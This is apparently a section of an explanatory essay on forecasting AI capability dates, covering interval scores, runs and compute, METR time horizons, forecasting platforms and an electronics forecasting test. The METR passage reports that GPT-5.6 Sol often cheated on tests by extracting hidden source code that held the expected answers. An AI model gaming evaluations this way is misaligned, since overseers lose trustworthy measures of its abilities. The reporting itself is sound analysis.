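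Scoring forecasts by coverage alone would favour vague ones. Among runs with an onset, the vague forecast has a 90% interval from 7,000 to 93,000 steps, which contains all seven onsets. The sharp forecast's interval, from 21,000 to 60,000 steps, contains six. An interval covering the whole training budget would contain every onset but would be useless. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) states the usual aim of making a forecast as narrow as possible while keeping its probabilities accurate.

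The interval score combines the two, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance between the interval and any outcome outside it. The sharp interval is about 38,000 steps wide and misses one onset by 8,500, so its average score is 62,500. The vague interval never misses, but its width alone gives it a worse score of 86,000. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that the interval score depends only on the two ends of the interval, while the CRPS depends on every quantile of the forecast.

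Coverage is also worth checking at more than one level. For each successful run, a forecaster can record the probability that the forecast gave to an earlier onset, assuming the run would succeed. Over many runs, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values clustered near 1 mean that onsets keep coming later than forecast, and values clustered at both ends mean that the intervals are too narrow.

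All of this takes more runs than most studies have. In the example, the vague forecast's average log score is 0.17 worse than the score of the forecast with sharp timing and p = 70%, but the standard error of the difference is 0.23, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If further runs varied as much as these ten, a gap of that size would need about 70 runs to reach two standard errors.

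## From a training run to a calendar date

A forecast for a single run gives the chance that the run will acquire an ability by a given step. Governments, companies and forecasting platforms more often ask in what year any model will first have it. The answer depends on how many large runs laboratories attempt, how fast their training methods improve and their compute grows, and how long they take to test and release a model.

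### The first success among many runs

Let p be the success probability of each run and F(t) the share of successful runs that have the ability by step t. If n runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them has the ability by then is

1 − (1 − p · F(t))^n

At the end of training, F is 1, so if ten laboratories each do one run with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one finds the ability is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

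More runs also bring the first onset forward. Suppose every run succeeds and the natural logarithm of the onset time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, a spread of about 15%. The median time of the earliest onset among ten runs is then about 20% earlier than the median for a single run. The assumed spread is roughly twice the typical spread between seeds in Kataria's grokking sweep.

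| Independent runs | At least one success, if p = 20% | Typical first onset, if every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | At the median |
| 3 | 49% | 12% earlier |
| 10 | 89% | 20% earlier |
| 30 | 99.9% | 26% earlier |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 31% earlier |

A forecaster can't combine the last two columns directly. If only 20% of runs succeed, ten runs produce two successes on average, and the earlier of two successes usually comes later than the earliest of ten would. In that case, if at least one of the ten runs succeeds, the first success typically comes only 8% before the median successful run.

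These shifts are small when measured in days. If the median onset falls on day 60 of a training run, a 20% shift is 12 days. Laboratories often start their large runs months apart, so the calendar date of onset would usually depend more on when a run starts than on its seed.

Real runs are correlated because laboratories share architectures, public training text and published methods. Suppose half of all recipes succeed with 40% of seeds and the other half never succeed. A run with a randomly chosen recipe still has a 20% chance of success. But if all ten runs use the same recipe, the chance of at least one success is only about 50%, compared with 89% for independent runs. If a fifth of recipes always work and the rest never do, ten runs of one recipe are no more likely to produce a success than one run. If half the variance in onset is common to all ten runs, the head start of the first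 run also shrinks, from 20% to about 15%.

Differences between recipes have the opposite effect. The errors of Kataria's power law had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log onset time. If ten laboratories chose recipes that differed by that much, the first onset would typically come 59% earlier than the median. The number of laboratories is therefore a poor guide to the first onset unless a forecaster also knows how much their recipes differ.

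### Converting compute into time

If the compute used for the largest runs grows by a factor g each year, and an ability turns out to need k times less compute than expected, it arrives earlier by

ln(k) / ln(g) years

With fivefold growth, needing 20% less compute brings the date forward by ln(1/0.8)/ln(5), or 0.14 years, which is about 51 days. If success is uncertain over a tenfold range of scale, that range covers 1.4 years. The table shows how both figures depend on the growth rate:

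| Yearly growth | 20% less compute | Tenfold range of scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 1.7 months | 1.4 years |
| 15 times | 1.0 month | 10 months |

The last row could represent fivefold growth in compute combined with recipes that each year need a third as much compute for the same result. All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the spread in onset or the width of the uncertain range for an advanced ability at frontier scale.

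Laboratories also scale up in steps. If compute grows fivefold a year and a laboratory trains a larger model every six months, each model uses about 2.2 times as much compute as the last. If a capability then needs 20% less compute, the date it appears stays the same about 72% of the time and moves six months earlier the other 28%, which still averages to a shift of 1.7 months.

Chance affects the date more when it determines whether a run succeeds at all. In the earlier example of success across scale, a single run has a 50% chance of success at 3.2 units of compute. Ten independent runs at 0.8 units each have a 50% chance of at least one success, and compute growing fivefold a year reaches that scale about ten months sooner. The gap would be smaller if the runs shared a recipe or the success curve were steeper.

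### A change in the pace of progress

The conversion assumes steady growth, which AI-assisted research may already have disrupted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this inside the AI company Anthropic. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, reports a main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. An ability that was two years away at the old pace would take about 18 months at the low end of this interval, 12 months at the main estimate and eight months at the high end.

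Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The cause of the acceleration matters for any extrapolation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's view that AI doing research probably accounts for most of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay critical of popular AI forecasts, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If AI is the main cause, the pace could keep rising as models improve, whereas a pace driven mainly by spending could fall back once budgets stop growing so quickly.

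### Delays before anyone knows

A model can acquire an ability months before the public learns of it. The laboratory first has to test for the ability and decide whether to release the model, and an outside evaluator may not publish a result until later. Each of these events has its own date, so a forecast question should specify which event settles it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes part of the delay. The tests should take about a day in theory, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because evaluators have to adapt the software that lets a model use tools, restart broken runs and check suspicious successes by hand. They also skip some models. In mid-2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published result. So a forecasting question that depends on this page could resolve late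 only because nobody had tested the right model.

Unreleased models can change the apparent trend as well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Someone who follows only public releases sees capabilities appear later and progress move more slowly.

### The intervals around METR's time horizons

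Many forecasts of AI dates start from METR's time horizons. To estimate one, METR gives a model a set of software tasks and records how long human experts take on each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve passes 50%, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

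The date when a model passes a two-hour horizon doesn't establish when it gains any particular ability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the benchmark averages in PolyPythias, the overall curve can be smooth even when models learn to do individual tasks at very different dates.

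METR (2026) calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and evaluation runs. An evaluation run is one of six attempts a finished model makes at each task. The intervals therefore show how the estimate might change with other tasks or attempts, but not how it might change if the developer had retrained the model with a new seed.

Even so, they are wide. The table converts each one into calendar time by assuming that the horizon doubles every four months:

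| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Width in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 to 66 | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 39 months |
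| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | Not given | |

The upper ends of the intervals are poorly constrained because the strongest models solve most of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that evaluators need tasks a model fails in order to set an upper limit on its ability. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but its interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

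For GPT-5.6 Sol, a scoring decision matters more than the statistical interval. The model often exploited faults in the tests, such as by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, a difference of over 18 months at the assumed pace. Discarding them removes several of the most informative long tasks and gives the very wide interval in the table. The evaluators consider none of the three values robust.

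The choice of tasks also changes the trend. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

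*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview covers 19 months instead of 11. A forecaster who extrapolates a horizon has to allow for error in both the starting horizon and its growth rate.

Equal ratios of human time also may not represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would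 pass quickly through the flat stretch, and a trend fitted there would predict later dates too early. The revised estimates also did better on proper scoring rules when tested on data not used in the fit.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

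AI models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone forecasting when AI will automate research could therefore get very different dates from the two kinds of task.

Data from inside AI companies point to a similar problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the real-work tasks models complete with 80% success are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so its exact value depends on the essay's assumptions.

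A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if real-work horizons also doubled every four months. But the essay finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the delay could be much longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the task, and someone already familiar with the work can be much faster. A forecast has to specify whose time it uses as well as the success rate it requires.

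### Dates from models, platforms and surveys

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's horizon now doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, an ability six doublings away would take 24 to 27 months to arrive. This three-month range is small compared with the uncertainty over where the horizon stands now and which horizon the ability requires. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100, although the group had expected real work to lag behind benchmarks.

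Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, combines many people's predictions. In late July 2026, its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) showed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. About 1,800 people had forecast the first question and 1,900 the second. The dates are about four years apart because the two questions use different criteria. That gap is far larger than the 12 days gained by the first of ten runs in the earlier example.

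The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked its expert panel about a demanding form of AGI, one better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

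The experts' answer does not mean a 50% chance by 2050. The forecast has the same two parts as a forecast for a single run, so the chance by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80), which must happen after 2050. This calculation is approximate because it uses the medians of two sets of answers. Multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median could give a different result. Still, quoting 2050 as the experts' median date without the condition makes their forecast sound earlier than it is.

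None of these forecasts appears to include an explicit term for variation between training runs. METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and attempts, and the AI Futures doubling time comes from a trend across different models. Metaculus forecasters and survey respondents may allow for lucky and unlucky runs, but we can't tell from a single date whether they did. Some of the variation enters indirectly, because an unusually good run adds to the scatter around the trend. But with only one published model per recipe, nobody can tell how much of that scatter comes from lucky runs and how much from better recipes.

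### A test of yearly forecasts in electronics

Few long-range AI forecasts can be scored yet, but other technologies have a longer record. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tested yearly forecasts for electronic components, using about 1.74 million product records. The records covered 204 capabilities, each a measured attribute such as switching frequency. For each capability, they asked whether the best level so far would improve by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next. They used the 99th percentile of products instead of the maximum, or the 1st percentile where lower values are better, so that a single unusual product would not determine the result.

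Their basic model used only the history of the frontier, including its recent growth and the time since the last advance. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted the model to earlier years and forecast that year. An advance followed 262 of the 2,393 forecasts (10.9%).

They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. They also calculated a calibration slope, which is 1 when the differences between forecasts are the right size and below 1 when the forecasts are too extreme.

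| Measure | Frontier history only | With 20 product and market indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0980 | 0.1048 |
| Calibration slope | 0.436 | 0.057 |

The basic model was overconfident. Its forecasts, measured in log odds, were spread more than twice as widely as they should have been. Always forecasting 10.9% would have given a Brier score of 0.0975, slightly better than the model's, although nobody could have known that exact rate beforehand.

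The extra indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and growth in the number of products, made the forecasts worse. The larger model made 122 forecasts between 20% and 30%, which averaged 24.0%, but advances followed only 10.7% of the time. It made only 40 forecasts between 30% and 40%. These averaged 34.6%, and advances followed 10.0% of the time.

The irregular timing of advances may explain some of the difficulty. In a study of 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial progress lasted only one observed year. After M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate, the time since the last advance was also a poor guide to when the next would come. A long-run growth rate can predict how much a component will improve over a decade but be of little use in predicting the year of an advance.

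Frontier AI differs from electronic components in its spending, pace and number of competing developers, so the 10.9% rate does not apply to it. Someone forecasting yearly AI advances could still run the same test by defining each advance beforehand, using only information from earlier years, and checking whether the forecasts beat a constant probability estimated from those years.
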